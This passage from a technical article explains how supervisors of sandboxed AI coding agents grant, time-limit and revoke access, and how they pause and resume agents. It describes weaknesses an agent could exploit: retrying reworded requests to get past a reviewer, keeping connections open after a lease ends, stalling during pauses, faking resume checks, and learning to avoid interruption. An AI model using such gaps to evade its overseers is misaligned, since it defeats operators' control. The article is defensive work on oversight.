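| Codex Auto-review, Trębacz and colleagues | 9.7% | 0.9% | 6 | 53 |
| Claude Code auto mode, Anthropic | 17% | 0.4% | 10 | 24 |
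| Auto mode stress test, besthub.dev | 70.3% | 31.9% | 42 | 1,895 |

Readers can't use the table to rank the products, because each team used different cases and a different definition of harm. Based on these results, the number of harmful requests that pass could be 6 or 42, and only a test on the operator's own requests can narrow the range.

How a person handles the held requests matters as much. In the invented case, the reviewer holds 54 harmful requests and 119 harmless ones, so a person has 173 to answer instead of 6,000. Nearly a third of them are harmful, which gives the person a good reason to read each one. But if that person refuses only 13.6% of the harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, about 47 of the 54 go ahead. Adding the 6 that the reviewer missed brings the total to 53. Without an automated reviewer, an equally inattentive person refusing at the same rate would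 let 52 go ahead.

Reversing an automated denial should take more effort than approving an ordinary prompt. In Codex, the user has to open a list of recent denials and pick one. According to OpenAI, this permits one retry of that exact action, and the automated reviewer checks the retry and can deny it again.

The result also depends on how rare harmful requests are. If only 0.1% of requests are harmful, the same reviewer lets through fewer than one harmful request on average, but it still holds about 120 harmless ones. Only about 4% of the held requests would then be harmful, and the person answering them would soon go back to approving requests by habit.

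Repeated attempts make a miss more likely. If the miss rate were 10% and each attempt were independent, an agent that tried 10 wordings of a harmful request would have a 65% chance of getting it through, compared with 27% for 3 wordings. Codex stops the agent's current turn after 3 denials in a row, or after 10 among the last 50 reviews. Claude Code hands over to a person after 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process if nobody is available.

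### Requests that nobody should be able to approve

The supervisor should have no way to grant operations that would do severe damage if a reviewer approved them by mistake. Examples are running the agent's command outside the sandbox and writing to the supervisor's files, including the record of approvals. The supervisor also shouldn't hand over a password or key when it can use the credential on the agent's behalf.

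Existing products have such lists. ZTAC refuses direct writes to Git's folder without sending them to the reviewer. OpenAI's Codex makes that folder and the folders that hold its own settings read-only in its default sandbox. Anthropic's auto mode has "hard denies" that cover sending code or secrets to outside destinations, and administrators can add their own.

ZTAC enforces its list by applying a fixed rule to a resolved path, so the result is the same every time. Auto mode relies on a classifier to recognise actions in a forbidden category, and in Anthropic's published tests the classifier missed some attempts to leak data. A builder should write the list as fixed rules wherever an operation acts on something identifiable, such as a path, and apply them before any model or person considers the request.

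A fixed refusal overrules the user, who owns the machine, but it still works when the user is tired, rushed or deceived. The tricked employee in Anthropic's February exercise, for example, would presumably have approved the agent's requests as well.

The list of banned requests has to be short, because people who can't get their work done will turn the protection off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Downloading an unfamiliar package is risky, but programmers need to do it, so the supervisor should hold that request rather than ban it. A programmer who needs to change Git's settings can type the command in their own terminal.

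## Lowering the perimeter for one task and raising it again

Once someone approves the package download, the supervisor has to relax a limit to allow it, then restore the limit. Relaxing the limit may mean changing only one entry in a list, but restoring it is harder because the agent may still have files, connections and processes that it acquired while the limit was relaxed.

### Who may change the state

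| From | To | Who may trigger it | What the supervisor checks | If nobody answers or a check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Opened | The operator, or a rule or reviewer that the operator has set up | The sender, the resolved object, the list of banned requests and the end time | The perimeter stays up, and the agent learns that it has no permission |
| Opened | Opened for longer | The same | That the lease is still running, the object is unchanged and the total time is under a cap | The lease ends on schedule |
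| Opened | Up | The supervisor's timer, the operator or the end of the task | That nothing acquired under the grant is still in use and the restored limit works | The supervisor stops the agent |
| Up or opened | Down | The operator alone, by starting a separate session without limits | That the choice came through the operator's own channel | The state does not change |
| Down | Up | The operator | That every unconfined process has ended and someone has reviewed the files it changed | The agent does not restart |

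The agent's request alone triggers none of these changes. The supervisor may close the perimeter early when the agent reports that its download has finished, but only if the operator wrote a rule for that. Grida's *Execution authority*, a specification for programs that host agents, lets a model request to use a grant that a user has recorded, but never lets it create or widen one. In Adom's Mac software, which runs shell commands for an AI, the AI can bring the approval window back to the front, but only a person can click its buttons.

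If nobody answers a request, the agent should get no new access. OpenClaw denies requests by default when the app that would show the prompt is unavailable. A technical failure shouldn't widen access either. If a command fails to start inside the sandbox, Grida forbids the host from responding by running it with full access.

A supervisor that crashes and restarts should begin with the perimeter up and no grants in force. Builders should be careful with grants that last for a "session", because a session can outlive the program that started it. In Docker's agent software, a resumed session keeps its stored permission mode. If a user chooses a permission mode without prompts one evening and resumes the session the next morning, that mode is still in force.

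### Five ways to satisfy a request, narrowest first

A grant is narrow if a hijacked agent could do little with it beyond the approved task. For the missing package, the options run as follows:

1. The supervisor does the operation itself. It downloads `datetools` 2.4.1, checks the file's hash and copies the file into a folder that the agent can read. The agent's own limits don't change, so the perimeter stays up.
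2. The supervisor hands over one open file. If the package is in the programmer's cache, the supervisor opens it for reading and passes the open file to the process that asked. That process can't use it to open the file next to it.
3. The supervisor adds one destination to the proxy's list. The installer can then reach the registry, but it can also request other packages or send data there.
4. The supervisor reruns one command outside the sandbox. The installer and everything it starts then have all the rights of the programmer's account, so the perimeter is down until the last of those processes exits.
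5. The supervisor lifts the limits for the whole session. Every later command runs with the programmer's full rights, whether or not it has anything to do with the package.

A supervisor that performs operations itself needs code for each kind, and all of that code joins the trusted computing base. This is worthwhile for common requests, such as package downloads, but not for something an agent needs once a year. For a package, the supervisor should only do the download. Any installation script inside is untrusted and should run in the sandbox.

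Handing over an open object also works for network access. Under Grida's rules, a program that needs one local connection receives that connection already made, but gets no general right to open others.

Adding a destination is riskier when several agents share one list. Suppose two agents have leases on the registry, and the first lease ends. If the supervisor removes the registry from the list, it breaks the second agent's download, and if it doesn't, the first agent keeps its access. Grida therefore ties each approved hostname and port to one running process instead of using a single global list.

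Rerunning a command in a new sandbox with one limit relaxed is better than running it outside the sandbox. Grida lets a host offer extra access for one reviewed command, up to a fixed ceiling, while the mandatory file restrictions stay in force. A supervisor can do this without any function that removes the sandbox.

It is hard to justify lifting every limit for a whole session to satisfy a single request. Grida allows full access only if the user explicitly chooses it, and the host must record before launch that the agent runs unconfined. During such a session, the host can't claim to protect any file or block any destination.

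### Why the floor stays fixed, and how nono works around it

A process can't loosen its own kernel rules, such as Landlock's, because any code running in it could then do the same, including code an attacker had planted. It can add a second set of rules, but the kernel then requires each operation to satisfy both sets, so the second can't grant any new access. If the first set doesn't allow access to the package cache, a second set that does has no effect. The supervisor can't edit a running process's rules either, so it has to start a new process with different rules or perform the operation on the old one's behalf.

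nono does the latter. On Linux, the mechanism in nono's code works like this:

1. The child installs a seccomp filter that holds the two main system calls for opening a file by name. The filter lets all other calls through.
2. The child applies its Landlock rules, a step that a comment in the code marks as irreversible.
3. A program in the sandbox tries to open the cached package. The kernel holds the call, and the supervisor reads the path from the program's memory and works out the full path if the program gave a relative one.
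4. If the answer is yes, the supervisor opens the file itself and has the kernel place the open file in the program. The held call then returns as an ordinary success, so the program needs no changes. If the answer is no, the program gets a permission error.

The supervisor opens the path it has already read, so the kernel doesn't read the program's memory again. This avoids the race that Sandlock also guards against. The supervisor also has to read the type of access correctly. One of the two calls passes it as a plain number, and the other passes the address of a structure in memory. According to nono's documentation, confusing them could lead the supervisor to grant more access than the program requested.

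nono installs its filter before Landlock, the reverse of Sandlock's order. A builder who copies this needs the supervisor to be answering calls before the child sets up its Landlock rules, since that set-up opens files too.

The supervisor can grant the agent access to files that the Landlock rules block. nono's documentation explains that the filter notifies the supervisor of requests for such paths. The supervisor isn't subject to the child's rules, so it can open the file and pass it to the agent, and Landlock doesn't revoke access to a file that is already open. nono also advertises that once a sandbox is in place "there is no API to expand permissions", but this applies to the process's own rules, not to what the agent can obtain through the supervisor. If the agent should never be given a certain private key, leaving the key out of the Landlock rules isn't enough. The supervisor also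 needs its own fixed rule against opening it.

If the supervisor lets the kernel continue a held call, Landlock still checks the path, so a program that swaps the path at the last moment can reach only what the floor permits. If the supervisor dies, Linux makes the held calls fail, and the agent can't open files by name until someone restarts it.

nono has a similar arrangement for the network on kernels whose version of Landlock lacks network rules. A second filter holds every attempt to connect, and the supervisor permits internet connections only to a proxy on the same machine. The process never gets the right to contact the registry directly, so the proxy can add or remove the registry without touching the kernel's rules.

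### How Codex, Zed and OpenShell escalate

| Product | What starts an escalation | What an approval changes | How long the approval lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | A command needs to leave the sandbox or use the network | The limits on that command | One action, or that type of action for the session |
| Zed | The agent asks, with a reason, before a tool runs | Permitted hosts, writable folders, or whether the command has a sandbox at all | One action, the current thread, or always |
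| OpenShell | The agent tries to reach a blocked site | Whether the supervisor connects to that site | An operator should test the installed version |

Codex and Zed can avoid the problem of permanent kernel rules because they set limits separately for each command. When a Codex command needs more access, a person or the automated reviewer decides whether to approve it, and an approved command starts with different limits. For unattended agents, an operator can use a setting, described in OpenAI's documentation from March 2026, that automatically rejects requests to leave the sandbox but still sends other kinds of prompt to the user.

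Zed turned its sandbox on by default in version 1.14. It can prompt the user to allow access to a named host, any host, a named folder, or almost the whole disk, or to run a command with no sandbox. If the approved folder's path points somewhere else by the time the command is due to start, Zed doesn't run the command.

If the user chooses "always", Zed saves the approval in its settings file, and it applies to later threads until someone removes it. Zed recommends the longer approvals only for access the user expects to need again, and one-time approvals for unfamiliar commands. Users can hover over a padlock in the thread to see what access is currently allowed, which is useful hours after they approved it.

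The platform can force a user to approve more access than a task needs. On macOS and Linux, Zed can open the network to the package registry alone. On Windows, Zed runs commands inside a Linux subsystem, where network access is all or nothing. Zed rejects requests for a single host there, so an agent that needs one package has to ask for unrestricted network access.

Narrow grants also fail for tools that ignore the proxy. Zed warns that SSH and some other programs may not work even after the user has approved the host, and suggests using HTTPS addresses instead. An agent that uses one of these programs may report that the approved access didn't work and ask for broader access. The approver should find out why the first grant failed before approving a broader one, because switching to an HTTPS address may be enough.

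OpenShell leaves the agent's file limits unchanged and makes network exceptions in the supervisor, so the agent doesn't have to restart. An operator can find out how long an approval lasts by approving a harmless site, then trying it again an hour later and once more after restarting the sandbox.

### Setting the length of a lease

None of Zed's three choices is a lease, because none ends at a set time. A thread might last ten minutes or a week. Adom's approval window does offer leases, of 1 hour or 24 hours, but each approval still covers a whole class of operations, including running commands, writing files and ending processes. At three commands a minute, the coding agent could run 180 commands under the 1-hour lease or 4,320 under the 24-hour one.

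At minute 10 of the running example, the operator gives the coding agent a 5-minute lease on registry access. About 15 of the agent's commands will run in that time. If the lease covers the entire sandbox, all of them can contact the registry, including a test script that doesn't need to. If the supervisor ties the lease to the installer's process instead, the other commands stay offline.

An approval needs a deadline for its first use as well as an end time for the access. One of the misunderstandings listed in UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* is that an approval stays valid until the agent uses it. For the package, the supervisor could allow ten minutes to start the download, then two minutes to finish it. A single five-minute lease is simpler, but an agent that spends most of it on a slow test may start the download just before the lease expires.

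Renewing a lease should require a new decision by a person or a rule. If the supervisor renewed a lease whenever the agent was still using it, a process could keep the perimeter open by sending a little data every few minutes. A cap on total lease time, say 15 minutes of registry access per session, limits the harm if a reviewer keeps clicking "approve".

The choice of clock matters on a laptop. Someone can change the date and time, and some system timers stop while the machine sleeps, so a five-minute lease could still have four minutes left the next day. Linux has a clock that counts time since start-up, including time asleep, and changing the date doesn't affect it. This clock resets when the machine restarts, so all leases should end then.

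### What outlives a grant

Removing a permission stops the agent from using it again, but doesn't undo what the agent has already done with it. For example, Linux normally checks permission when a process opens a file, not at each read, so a process that received the cached package can keep reading it after the grant ends. Linux has no general system call to revoke access to an open file. nono marks the files it hands over so that they close when the process switches to a new program, but a plain copy of the process keeps them open. If the supervisor may need to stop access partway, it can read the file itself and pass the contents along in pieces.

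Established connections can also outlast the lease. A rule that checks each attempt to connect doesn't affect existing connections. Many firewalls accept traffic on established connections before checking any other rule, so removing the registry from the permitted list may not stop current traffic. Installers often send many requests over one connection, so a process could request new packages long after the lease ended.

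Background processes keep the limits they started with. If an approved command with network access leaves a server running, that server and its children still have network access after the command appears to have finished. The same can happen with helper agents. Under Grida's rules, changing the main agent's permissions doesn't affect work that a helper has already accepted, so a helper that started during a period of full access could keep that access after the user switches the main agent back.

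Some changes last even after every process has ended. The package is still installed, which is what the programmer wanted, but the command may also have changed a settings file or a script that another program will run later. If the agent logged in to a service, its access token may keep working until the service cancels it. The harness has probably added the contents of any file the agent read to the list of messages it sends to the model's provider on each pass, and no change to the perimeter can recall text that has already been sent.

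For each grant, a supervisor should therefore list the processes that used it, as well as the connections opened and files handed over under it. To catch altered files, the supervisor can record the state of the writable folders before the grant and compare them afterwards.

### The connection opened at 14:50

The coding agent's registry lease runs from 10:00 to 15:00, in minutes and seconds since the session began. The agent spends most of that time on tests, and its installer connects to the registry at 14:50. The package is 12 MB and arrives at 1 MB a second, so the download would not finish until 15:02.

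| Time | A supervisor that checks only new connections | A supervisor that relays the bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 14:50 | Finds the registry on the list and allows the connection | Finds the registry on the list, connects to it and copies data in both directions |
| 15:00 | Refuses new connections, while the old one continues | Refuses new connections and closes both ends of the old one |
| 15:02 | The download finishes | The download has failed with 2 MB missing |
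| 15:02 to 40:00 | The installer can keep using the connection | The installer has no route to the registry |

The supervisor that checks only new connections is more convenient if the installer is safe. If it isn't, a connection opened during the five-minute lease can stay open until the session ends at 40:00. In the extra 25 minutes, a process sending 1 MB a second could upload 1.5 GB. The supervisor's records would still show that the lease had ended on time.

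The relaying supervisor can enforce the end time because the data passes through it. It can close a connection without decrypting the traffic, but it can't see which package the installer is requesting. It can also limit how much data is sent in each direction. A package request takes a few kilobytes, so a 100 KB cap on outgoing data would leave ample room for it and block most large uploads.

If the supervisor hands a network connection to the agent and keeps a copy of the socket, it can still cut the connection. Shutting down its copy ends the connection for every process that shares the socket. Open files can't be cut off this way.

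Cutting the connection when the lease ends can interrupt a download. The installer should reject the incomplete file when it checks the hash, and the agent then has to ask for access again. Telling the agent the end time in advance helps, as does a fixed grace period of perhaps 30 seconds for transfers already under way, which the operator should approve as part of the lease. If the supervisor downloads the package itself, it can finish that one transfer without leaving the agent a connection.

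OpenShell and Airlock both send the agent's traffic through a relay outside the sandbox, so their supervisors can cut it off, but they may not do so when a rule changes. To check, a reviewer can start a slow download from a test server, remove the server from the policy and see whether the data stops.

### Raising the perimeter again

When the lease ends, the supervisor works through five steps:

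1. **Stop new work.** It marks the lease as ended, refuses new connections to the registry and holds the agent's next tool calls. If it cut the old connections first, the installer could reconnect straight away.
2. **Cut the connections.** It closes everything that the lease allowed, on both sides of the relay.
3. **End or restart the processes.** It ends every process that had the extra access or received an open file, including background servers and helper agents. On Linux it can kill an entire cgroup at once, whereas a list of process numbers may miss a process that started a moment ago.
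4. **Reapply the rules.** It starts any replacement processes under the original policy, which it reads from its own protected copy, and deletes approvals that belonged to the lease.
5. **Test.** From inside the sandbox, it tries to connect to the registry and to reopen any file it handed over. Both attempts should fail. It also tries something that the policy permits, because a connection can fail simply because the network is down.

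The supervisor should record the perimeter as up and let the agent continue only after these steps succeed. If a step fails or takes too long, the supervisor should end the whole sandbox. A successful start doesn't prove that every limit is back. For example, when the kernel enforces only some of the requested Landlock rules, nono continues and notes this in its debugging log. It reports an error if the kernel enforces none.

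The procedure is much easier if the approved command runs in its own sandbox. The supervisor starts the installer in a separate sandbox with access to the registry and one writable folder, and the agent's other processes never receive that access. When the lease ends, the supervisor closes the relay and destroys the separate sandbox. It then checks the package and copies it into the project, where the agent can rerun the failing test with the network off. By Wang and Zheng's figures, starting an additional sandbox takes between 6 and 300 milliseconds, which is short compared with a download.

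Sometimes the agent's main process needs the access itself, for instance to log in to a service. Restarting that process to change its access can discard a half-finished edit or a test server that took minutes to start. The agent should save its work before such a lease begins, and the supervisor should tell the agent afterwards which processes the restart ended. Otherwise the agent may mistake a missing server for a bug in the project and try to fix it.

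## Pausing and resuming the agent

A supervisor may have to stop the agent for a few minutes while a reviewer answers a request, or overnight because a log entry looks wrong. Products use the word "pause" for at least four different operations, and in the least restrictive one the agent's programs keep running.

### Four operations called a pause

| Kind of pause | What stops at once | What goes on | What the agent may lose |
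|---|---|---|---|
| The harness waits before its next step | New model calls and new tool calls | Commands already running, timers, remote jobs, requests already sent | Nothing |
| The operating system freezes the processes | Every program in the frozen group | Remote jobs, requests already sent, deadlines | Connections that time out, and everything in memory if the machine restarts |
| The supervisor suspends a VM or saves it as a snapshot | Every program in the VM and its kernel | The same | Network connections |
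| The supervisor ends the agent and later restarts it from stored state | Every program | The same | Everything in memory, including background servers |

Pausing the agent does not stop work it has started on other machines. If the coding agent has started a build on a remote server, the build continues in all four cases. The supervisor therefore needs its own list of the agent's remote jobs and a way to cancel each one.

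Having the harness wait is the pause with the least overhead, and it suits ordinary approvals. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, a guide to a toolkit for building agents, recommends keeping the harness outside the sandbox, where it can store approvals and recovery data while the workspace stays unchanged. If the pause begins while the model is generating an answer, the harness has to hold any tool call in that answer. The supervisor can't rely on this pause for safety, because a faulty or hijacked harness could keep running the agent.

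### Freezing the processes

On Linux, the signal SIGSTOP stops a process and SIGCONT continues it. A process can't block SIGSTOP, but its parent can detect it, and the process itself can catch SIGCONT and react. *Cgroup Freezer*, in the Linux kernel documentation, gives an example in which one command shell runs inside another, and stopping and then continuing the inner shell causes both to exit.

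Pausing an agent with signals can also conflict with other uses of those signals. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock can limit processor time by repeatedly stopping and continuing the sandboxed processes. If an operator paused the agent with SIGSTOP while that limit was active, Sandlock's next SIGCONT would presumably resume it.

The cgroup freezer avoids these problems. The supervisor puts the agent in its own cgroup at the start. To pause the agent, it writes "1" to the group's `cgroup.freeze` file, and the kernel stops every process in that group and any group beneath it. The frozen processes can't detect the freeze through signals. According to the Linux kernel documentation, freezing may take some time, so the supervisor has to wait until the group's `cgroup.events` file shows "frozen 1" before it reports a pause.

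Confirmation that the group has frozen may never arrive. Gushchin explains in *cgroup*, the note that accompanied the current freezer's code, that the freezer doesn't stop the kernel's own threads. If the group contains one, that thread keeps running and the group never counts as frozen. A supervisor should set a time limit, perhaps two seconds, and kill the group if the confirmation hasn't arrived by then.

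The agent must not be able to write to the freeze file or move processes between groups, because a process that leaves a frozen group starts running again. Xie (2026), in a proposed change to the kernel's *Documentation/cgroup-v2*, warns that the kernel doesn't check whether the writer has permission to signal the processes in the group. Passing on an open file descriptor for the freeze file gives the recipient the same power. A builder who lets the agent control its own cgroup, perhaps to limit its test runs, should check that this control doesn't include the group that the supervisor freezes.

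Frozen programs keep their memory, open files and locks, so a frozen Git command may stop the programmer from using the repository. Deadlines also pass during the freeze, so the test suite may report timeouts afterwards even though the code is fine. The supervisor should tell the agent how long the pause lasted, or the agent may look for a bug that doesn't exist.

### Suspending a virtual machine

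Firecracker can pause a VM's virtual processors and leave its memory in place. It can then take a snapshot, which writes the memory and the state of the virtual hardware to files. The operator has to copy the VM's disk separately while the VM is still paused. If the disk changes after the snapshot, the restored programs will have outdated information in memory about their files.

Network connections may not survive a restore. According to an older copy of Firecracker's documentation, the restored VM also closes its open VM sockets. A supervisor outside a VM usually communicates with the agent's side over such a socket, so it has to reconnect and authenticate the other end again before it accepts any control request.

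A snapshot also contains any secrets that were in memory, a problem that *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) raises for cryptographic keys. Firecracker treats its snapshot files as trusted and checks only one of them, and only for accidental damage, so anyone who can write to the files could change the agent's programs while they are paused. The supervisor should encrypt and sign the files and keep them where the agent can't reach them. A design like Airlock's, which gives the agent only fake credentials, also keeps the real ones out of the snapshot.

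AWS offers this kind of pause in its Lambda MicroVMs service, which suspends a coding session after the user has been away for a set time (InfoQ, 2026). According to AWS's *Running and using MicroVMs*, the service detects inactivity from the traffic arriving at the VM's web address. An agent running tests for 20 minutes may receive no traffic during that time. With the 15-minute limit in AWS's example, the service would then suspend it before the tests finished. AWS advises turning off automatic suspension for such work or setting a longer limit.

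The service also deletes each VM after at most 8 hours, including suspended time, so an operator can't leave an agent paused over a weekend. AWS's example settings delete a VM after 30 minutes of suspension.

### Ending the agent and restarting it

For a long pause, the supervisor can save the agent's files and messages, end every process, and start new ones later. OpenAI's toolkit separates three saved items:

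- The run state holds the model's messages, the state of its tools, its approvals and its position in the task.
- The session state lets the harness reconnect to an existing sandbox.
- The snapshot holds saved workspace files for a new sandbox. Unlike Firecracker's snapshot, it doesn't hold running programs.

The agent loses its background servers and anything it hadn't written to disk. But every new process starts under the current policy, whereas a frozen process keeps its old kernel rules.

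When a run restarts in OpenAI's toolkit, however, the harness creates a new sandbox only if it has no existing session to use. It uses a live session if the application supplies one, otherwise the session recorded in the run state, otherwise a separately saved session. The manifest, which lists the starting files, users and environment settings, applies only to a new sandbox. If an operator removes a folder from the manifest and resumes the old session, the agent therefore still has the folder. To apply the change, the operator has to check that the saved files don't include the folder's contents, then start a new sandbox from those files.

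### Who may pause and who may resume

Whichever kind of pause a builder chooses, the supervisor can apply the same four rules:

1. The perimeter is at least as strict during the pause as it was before.
2. The agent may ask for a pause.
3. Only the operator, or the supervisor under a rule that the operator wrote, may resume the agent.
4. Resuming the agent doesn't grant any request that was pending.

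People watch a paused agent less closely, so a pause is a bad time to leave extra access open. The supervisor can often revoke access it has granted. Sandlock, for example, lets its supervisor tighten some limits, including network access, without restarting the command. If the operator paused the agent because its behaviour looked suspicious, the supervisor should close every connection and cancel every grant. This would be excessive when the agent is only paused for an ordinary approval, since it might lose a download several times a day. In that case, the supervisor can let leases expire on schedule.

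Letting the agent ask for a pause has little downside and gives it something safe to do when it's confused or its instructions conflict. The agent could misuse this by pausing until a careful reviewer goes home, or by stopping halfway through a change to a database. To limit stalling, the supervisor can refuse to extend any grant during the pause and let someone other than the agent decide when to resume. To avoid half-finished changes, the supervisor can finish or undo the current operation before pausing, if the operator has marked that operation as unsafe to interrupt.

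If the agent could also resume itself, it could end any pause it disagreed with. A pause can also end by accident. Lambda MicroVMs has an optional setting that wakes a suspended VM when traffic arrives at its address. AWS requires an access token with every request, and *Best practices for Lambda MicroVMs* recommends tokens that last 15 to 30 minutes, but any program with a valid token might wake the VM. For example, a remote build could wake it by reporting a result. Automatic waking makes sense when the service suspended the VM to save money, but the operator should switch it off if the supervisor ever pauses agents for safety.

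The rule about pending requests is mainly for the user. Someone who clicks "resume" is agreeing to let the agent continue, not to a particular download, so the interface should have a separate button for each decision. OpenAI's run state includes approvals, so a supervisor built around that toolkit should check each restored approval against its own records and ignore any it can't find there.

### Waiting for an approval with programs in the background

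The coding agent's request for `datetools` reached its reviewer at 14:32. The harness is waiting for the answer, and the screen shows the agent as paused. But the agent had already started a web server for the tests and a program that reruns the tests whenever a file changes. The repository's code can therefore still run while the reviewer decides, and it can contact a documentation site that the agent has a lease on until 14:45.

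Leaving background programs running while the agent waits for approval doesn't loosen the perimeter, so it satisfies the perimeter rule. This is reasonable for a wait of a few minutes, because freezing the test server each time would break useful work. The screen should show "waiting for approval, 2 programs running" instead of "paused". If nobody answers within a set time, perhaps ten minutes, the supervisor should freeze the background programs too.

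Now suppose the operator sees something odd in the log at 14:34 and orders a pause. The reviewer, unaware of the pause, approves the package at 14:36. The approval ends the wait for the reviewer, but it shouldn't restart the agent, because the operator's pause is still in force. The supervisor therefore has to record each reason for a pause separately and let the agent run only when no reason remains.

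Linux can enforce this. A cgroup stays frozen as long as any cgroup above it is frozen, even if something unfreezes the cgroup itself. The supervisor can put the agent in one cgroup inside another, using the inner one for its own pauses and the outer one for the operator's. If the approval code can write only to the inner cgroup's freeze file, an error in that code can't undo the operator's pause.

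### The resume procedure

When the agent has been away for more than a moment, the supervisor can bring it back in eight steps:

1. **Check the order to resume.** The supervisor confirms that it came from the operator or from a rule, and that no other reason for a pause remains.
2. **Restore the agent without letting it run.** A VM loaded from a Firecracker snapshot starts in the paused state unless the caller asks for an immediate resume. If the supervisor had the agent's cgroup inside the VM frozen before taking the snapshot, the VM's operating system can start and repair itself while the agent stays still.
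3. **Reload the policy.** The supervisor reads its protected copy and compares every limit with what is in force. It restarts any process whose kernel rules are out of date.
4. **Drop expired grants and requests.** It uses its own clock for this and ignores the one in the sandbox.
5. **Correct the sandbox's clock.** A restored VM's clock continues from the moment of the snapshot. According to Prisma, a company that runs applications on Firecracker, a setting called `clock_realtime` moves the clock forward during the restore. UAPI Group's *UAPI.13 VMClock* specifies a virtual device that gives a VM accurate time from its host.
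6. **Refresh the random numbers.** The operating system reseeds its generator, and the supervisor restarts programs that keep a generator of their own.
7. **Renew credentials and reconnect.** This comes after the clock, because programs can't judge whether a certificate has expired if they have the wrong date.
8. **Settle unfinished steps, then release the agent.** The supervisor finds out what happened to any operation that the pause interrupted. It then tells the agent the time, which permissions ended and which background programs no longer exist.

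AWS lets an application do some of this work in a "resume hook", a piece of the application's own code that the service calls before a resumed VM counts as running. The hook can refresh credentials and check connections, and incoming traffic waits until it reports success. But the hook runs inside the VM, so an agent that has taken over the VM could report success without doing the work. The supervisor should use the hook only for repairs and make its own checks from outside the VM.

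### Random numbers after a snapshot

Programs get unpredictable numbers, such as encryption keys, from a generator whose next output depends on its current state. A VM snapshot saves that state, so two VMs resumed from the same snapshot may produce the same secret key or one-time number.

By Firecracker's standard, a snapshot is safe if the original VM ends without running again and only one new VM resumes from it. Any second use is insecure, even if the first resumed VM has ended. Rewinding an agent to an earlier point requires such a second use. When the supervisor resumes a paused agent, it should therefore mark the snapshot as used and refuse to load it again without the refresh in step 6.

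On common PC hardware, Linux 5.18 and later automatically reseed the kernel's random number generator when a VM is restored. Firecracker triggers this by giving each restored VM a new 16-byte identifier and notifying its kernel. The new randomness takes effect after a short delay, which is another reason to keep the agent frozen for a moment after the VM starts. Chalios (2022), an AWS engineer, pointed out that generators inside other programs, and identifiers those programs have already created, remain identical across restored copies. *Random generator state cloning*, from the documentation of the encryption library Mbed TLS, also addresses applications with their own generator separately.

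AWS's *Working with snapshots* recommends encryption libraries that take their randomness from the operating system, and AWS supplies a modified version of the widely used OpenSSL library that does this. An operator can't check every program an agent might install, so restarting the agent's programs after a rewind is more dependable.

### A two-hour pause

Suppose the reviewer approves the package at 14:36 in an otherwise undisturbed session, and at 14:39:50 the agent sends a newly signed request to use the approval. The operator pauses the agent at 14:40, before the supervisor has read the request, and resumes it at 16:40. The agent also has a one-hour credential for the project's issue tracker.

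| Item | Issued | Expires | Time left at the pause | At the resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential, 1 hour | 14:10:00 | 15:10:00 | 30 minutes | Expired 90 minutes ago |
| Approval, 10 minutes | 14:36:00 | 14:46:00 | 6 minutes | Expired 114 minutes ago |
| Signed request, 30 seconds | 14:39:50 | 14:40:20 | 20 seconds | Expired almost 2 hours ago |

The supervisor refuses the old request, deletes the approval and obtains a new credential. If the agent still needs the package, it signs another request, and the reviewer sees one more prompt.

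Letting these timers run during a pause adds one approval prompt, which is a small burden for a pause of this length. Stopping them would avoid the repeat approval but keep the original one valid until 16:46. By then the reviewer may have left, and the registry may have withdrawn the package because someone found malicious code in it. The builder couldn't stop the credential's timer anyway, because the issue tracker keeps its own time and stopped accepting the credential at 15:10.

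If the operator had resumed the agent after five minutes instead, the approval would still have been valid for another minute. The supervisor could have accepted it after the usual check that the object hadn't changed. After a pause for suspicious behaviour, the supervisor should delete all approvals, regardless of age.

If the supervisor restored a snapshot but skipped step 5, the sandbox's clock would read 14:40 when the real time was 16:40. The agent would sign its new request with a time two hours in the past, and the supervisor would refuse the request and every retry as old messages. Programs in the sandbox would also treat the old credential as valid for another half hour and get unexplained login errors.

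### Preventing a step from running twice

Two seconds before the pause, the agent asked the supervisor to post a comment in the issue tracker. The supervisor sent the comment, but the operator's pause cut the connection before a reply arrived. After the resume, the harness has no result for this step. If it retries the request, the tracker may get two identical comments. A duplicate comment is only a nuisance, but repeating a payment or a database change could be serious.

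The supervisor can prevent most repeats by keeping a log. It gives each step an identifier, writes "started" before it sends anything, and writes "finished" with the result afterwards. At the resume, it looks up the interrupted step:

| What the log contains | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|
| No entry | Runs the step if the policy still allows it |
| "Started" and "finished" | Returns the stored result without running the step |
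| "Started" only | Asks the remote service whether the operation happened |

In the last case, it helps if the supervisor sent the step's identifier along with the operation. Many payment services, for example, accept such an identifier and ignore a second operation that carries it. If the remote service offers no way to check, a person has to decide whether to repeat the operation. The supervisor shouldn't guess, because repeating the operation and leaving it out can both do harm.

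The step's identifier has to stay the same across retries, so it can't also serve as ZTAC's request identifier or one-time number, which must be new each time.

Resuming from a snapshot makes repeated actions more likely. If the supervisor took the snapshot at 14:39, before the agent posted the comment, the resumed agent has no memory of the comment and posts it again. The supervisor can catch this only if its own log was outside the snapshot. Its records of used approvals and total spending also need to be outside, because if they were restored to their 14:39 state, the agent could use a one-time approval twice.

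Changes to local files are easier to handle. Sandlock can capture a command's file changes separately and apply or discard them when the command ends. If the supervisor has to kill a command during a pause, it can discard the half-finished changes and run the command again from the start. Discarding file changes doesn't undo messages the command has already sent to other machines.

### Why a stop must not depend on the agent

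An agent might fail to stop because of a bug, a planted instruction, or something it learned in training. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong analysed the last of these for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside, and fetching is worth more. It often rains, and when it does, a person switches the robot off and carries it indoors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fetching earns 10 points, sorting earns 6, and the person interrupts half of the trips outside, which then earn nothing. A trip outside now averages 5 points, so the robot learns to stay inside. The person meant only to protect the robot from the rain, but the interruptions changed what it learned. A robot that learns this way might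 also learn to avoid the person.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it ends up behaving as though they would never happen again. Whether it does depends on how it updates its estimates. Let Q(s, a) be its estimate of the total future reward for taking action a in situation s. After the action, it receives a reward r and finds itself in situation s′. Two common methods then move the estimate towards different targets, where γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight:

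- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) among all possible next actions a′
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that actually came next

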